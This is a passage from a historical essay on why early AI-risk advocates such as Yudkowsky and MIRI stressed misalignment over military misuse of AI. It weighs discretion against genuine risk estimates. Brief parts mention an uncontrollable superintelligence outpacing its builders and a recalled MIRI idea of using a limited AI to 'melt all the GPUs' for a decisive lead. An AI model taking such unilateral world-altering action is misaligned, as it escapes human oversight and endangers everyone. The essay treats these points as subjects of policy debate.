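Tomasik's friend feared that governments would react too strongly to talk of AI, but in the same period Yudkowsky expected them to barely react. At the October meeting he ranked several dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand only the first three. In January he recalled Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and said that a modern Einstein's letter "does not get read by Obama". Karnofsky disagreed, according to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014).

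Someone who expects the president to ignore the letter has little reason to fear that it will start an arms race. In 2013 and 2014 Yudkowsky had a low opinion of governments, which is evidence that discretion was not his motive.

Yudkowsky had worried more about government attention in 2001. In an email that the journalist Declan McCullagh circulated with permission as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, he said there was a good chance that the government would "interfere and mess up the Singularity" (Yudkowsky, 2001). He did not say how or mention weapons.

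MIRI also commissioned Jonah Sinick to examine how well policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and published the first results in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* in 2013. Sinick and Muehlhauser identified six ways a past event could be similar. For example, the threat might arrive at an unpredictable time, preparing for it might take years of careful work, and policy-makers might have strong personal reasons to deal with it.

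Most of the cases were poor fits. Climate change does most of its harm to poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have less at stake personally. Smallpox had been killing people for thousands of years before the campaign to eradicate it. Solar storms that damage power grids were too small a problem. Even at the highest estimate, $30 billion a year, they would cost $1.5 trillion over fifty years, whereas the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion.

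The financial crisis was a closer match because it hurt a very broad range of people, including many in power, who still failed to recognise the problem and coordinate to prevent it. Sinick found overconfidence about unlikely disasters and a tendency to assume that a risk was some other agency's job. He called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal successfully with AI. But he had based this mainly on one book, and MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Sinick looked only briefly at the Cuban missile crisis, and MIRI put off studying nuclear proliferation, which is probably the best parallel for an AI race.

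The study provides little evidence about governments but some about MIRI. Its stated purpose was to help decide how much effort AI risk deserved compared with other concerns, and it did not cover what the public should be told. MIRI had also promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange with light editing, which an organisation afraid to discuss how states might handle AI would not have done.

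The pseudonymous essayist Gwern was gloomier. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, which Gwern posted on LessWrong, is set in a country called Nacirema ("American" spelled backwards). Nacirema uses a revolutionary technology in a poor foreign country, killing hundreds of thousands of people. A scientific genius proposes threatening Nacirema's main rival with destruction unless it accepts inspections. The politicians never issue the ultimatum, and the rival catches up in half the time experts had predicted. Gwern then reveals that the technology is nuclear fission, the genius is John von Neumann and the events took place seventy years earlier.

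Nuclear weapons should have been an easy test for politicians. Everyone could see the danger after Hiroshima, famous scientists gave warnings, and the United States had several years in which to act. Gwern implied that if politicians failed that test, they will probably fail with AI. One reader answered that politicians had been right to reject von Neumann's plan, because it would have required inspectors in every country and a willingness to destroy anyone who resisted, forever. Gwern replied that controlling uranium ore and a few specialised goods and experts would have been enough. If the reader was right, the parable is much weaker evidence of how politicians would handle AI.

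The governments in Gwern's story are quick to build a weapon and slow to cooperate, unlike the inattentive officials Yudkowsky expected. Discretion would make the most sense with such governments, because warning them risks an arms race and achieves little else. Gwern nevertheless published the story and put the arms race at its centre.

### Building it first

MIRI's own plans gave it another reason to avoid governments. When Yudkowsky predicted government interference in his 2001 email, he also wrote that his institute was begging for money to start writing AI code. In 2004 he described the hope of setting a superintelligence in motion before anyone else "throws something together". At the October 2013 meeting he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it." He added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement, but whoever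 did it would need to have cared about safety from the beginning.

A government that took an interest in a project to build friendly AI first might confiscate it or fund a faster rival. The group behind the project might also prefer not to dwell on how much power the first builder would have. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argues that success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world, and that most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known.

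In a comment on the same post, someone who took part in discussions at MIRI recalled that people there considered what a limited AI could do to make the world safe. One idea was to melt all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. This person suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, and was told that it had to be much bigger than that. If this is accurate, people at MIRI were thinking of a decisive lead in AI as something a well-meaning group could use. Another commenter, who had known MIRI's researchers for about a decade, insisted that planning to take over the world was different from advising whoever builds such an AI on how to use it, and he saw evidence only of advising.

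These are all later recollections, and none includes the claim that the plan made MIRI keep quiet about weapons. The timing somewhat supports the idea that the plan kept MIRI away from governments. According to its fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025), MIRI focused on technical research from 2000 to about 2022, and it began serious work with policy-makers only afterwards. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and made officials much easier to interest, so the change might have happened anyway.

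The plan to build a superintelligence does less to explain why MIRI wrote about misalignment. In 2004 Yudkowsky published his hope of building one, together with a long discussion of whose wishes it should serve, so he was hardly hiding the question of power. The plan also rested on an estimate of risk, because only someone who expected everyone else to get an AI's goals wrong had much reason to attempt it with a small charity.

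### After the race began

By 2025 the American government was openly describing AI as a race, and silence could no longer prevent one. That year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, as quoted by MIRI, is that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book's argument, like Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard 22 years earlier, does not depend on who the builder is.

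The book also reached people in national security, whom a discreet writer would once have avoided. A retired three-star general and several former directors of the White House National Security Council endorsed it. MIRI's staff now meet national security professionals and have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. If Yudkowsky had privately believed for two decades that AI would make a usable weapon, and had kept quiet to avoid exciting the military, he could now have said so to a receptive audience, but he and Soares told that audience that nobody could use it.

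This is good but limited evidence that the emphasis came from an estimate of risk. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop building toward superintelligence, and the claim that no one can control one is a strong argument for stopping, so people who had privately come to worry more about misuse might have written the same book.

The emphasis might also have lasted out of habit. A commenter on MIRI's fundraising appeal, quoting Clara Collier's Asterisk review of the book, complained that Yudkowsky had never explained an important change of mind. As late as 2015 or 2016, according to the commenter, he had thought symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, was more likely to lead to general intelligence than deep learning, the method behind today's systems. He still feared misalignment after he changed his mind. That may be because the argument is strong enough to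 apply to both kinds of AI, or because he was convinced before he had the argument, and neither explanation involves discretion.

Below the same appeal, a MIRI employee wrote that MIRI had made its research private by default because it feared speeding up AI, but that people made a little too much of this. The employee recalled that MIRI did not publish full lists of its projects and budgets mainly because it wanted to try unusual things without having to justify each one, but said this account was not MIRI's official position.

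It would also help to find an early advocate who once stressed misalignment, later gave misuse more weight and explained why. Nobody in the original circle is a clear example. Amodei comes closest, although in 2013 he was more a critic of MIRI than an advocate. When Yudkowsky raised his old smiley-face AI example at the October meeting, Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that answers questions.

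*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a later critique, complains that Amodei emphasises hostility towards China over cooperation and ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another. If this description is fair, Amodei, who worried less than Yudkowsky about misalignment in 2013, later had more to say about rival states, as one would expect if risk estimates determine emphasis. But this is one unfriendly account of one man, and his emphasis could also be explained by his company's competition with Chinese ones.

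FHI's 2017 turn to studying malicious uses of AI is just as hard to interpret. Its researchers may have decided that discretion no longer served a purpose, or they may have noticed that AI had become good enough for criminals to use.

### When one belief supplies two reasons

Apart from Tomasik's essay, there is very little direct testimony that advocates were discreet about weapons. There seems to be no known interview, letter or memoir in which Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman or Muehlhauser says he played down AI as a weapon for fear of starting a race. Bostrom developed the theory of information hazards, but that does not show that he applied it to his own writing about armies. Shulman wrote about arms races under his own name from 2009. The lack of testimony proves nothing by itself, since discreet people leave few traces. Still, Muehlhauser and Soares talked fairly openly about why MIRI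 kept technical work private, and they could have mentioned weapons then.

Tomasik, who was concerned about races, also had a different forecast from Yudkowsky's. In the abstract of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he wrote that there was a "decent chance" that governments would be the first to build general AI. Yudkowsky had thought academic and corporate researchers were the main danger, so he had less reason to think about what governments might do.

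The two motives are hard to separate because the same belief can produce both. A 2023 TIME essay on AI races points out that one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Someone who believes this will judge misalignment to be the greater danger. For strategic reasons, they will also want to tell governments that the prize is worthless, to discourage them from racing. Both motives lead to the same essay, and the writer may never have asked which mattered more.

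One way to separate them is to ask what would have changed the writer's mind. In 2003 Yudkowsky more or less answered that question. He listed six beliefs on which he thought Hibbard's political proposals depended:

- AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same technology.
- AIs improve gradually, with no sudden takeoff and no single "first" AI.
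- Anyone can give an AI whatever morality they like.
- Officials can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe.
- Society has conflicts of interest with the builders that officials can understand and that are worth voting on.

Yudkowsky rejected all six beliefs because he had a different model of AI. The beliefs concern how AI works, what officials can understand and what people would have to fight over, not the effects of discussing the subject. If he had come to accept them, he would probably have written much more about corporations and armies, whether or not he feared a race. Losing his fear of a race would not by itself have given him a new reason to take military AI seriously, so discretion about weapons seems to have had little effect on his emphasis on misalignment.

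Discretion may have mattered more to people who took state rivalry seriously but kept it out of their main message. Tomasik is the only one of them who put the worry in writing, and even he did not base his priorities on it. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he suspected that research like MIRI's did more good than promoting international cooperation, and he suggested promoting cooperation as an option for donors who did not want to give to MIRI.
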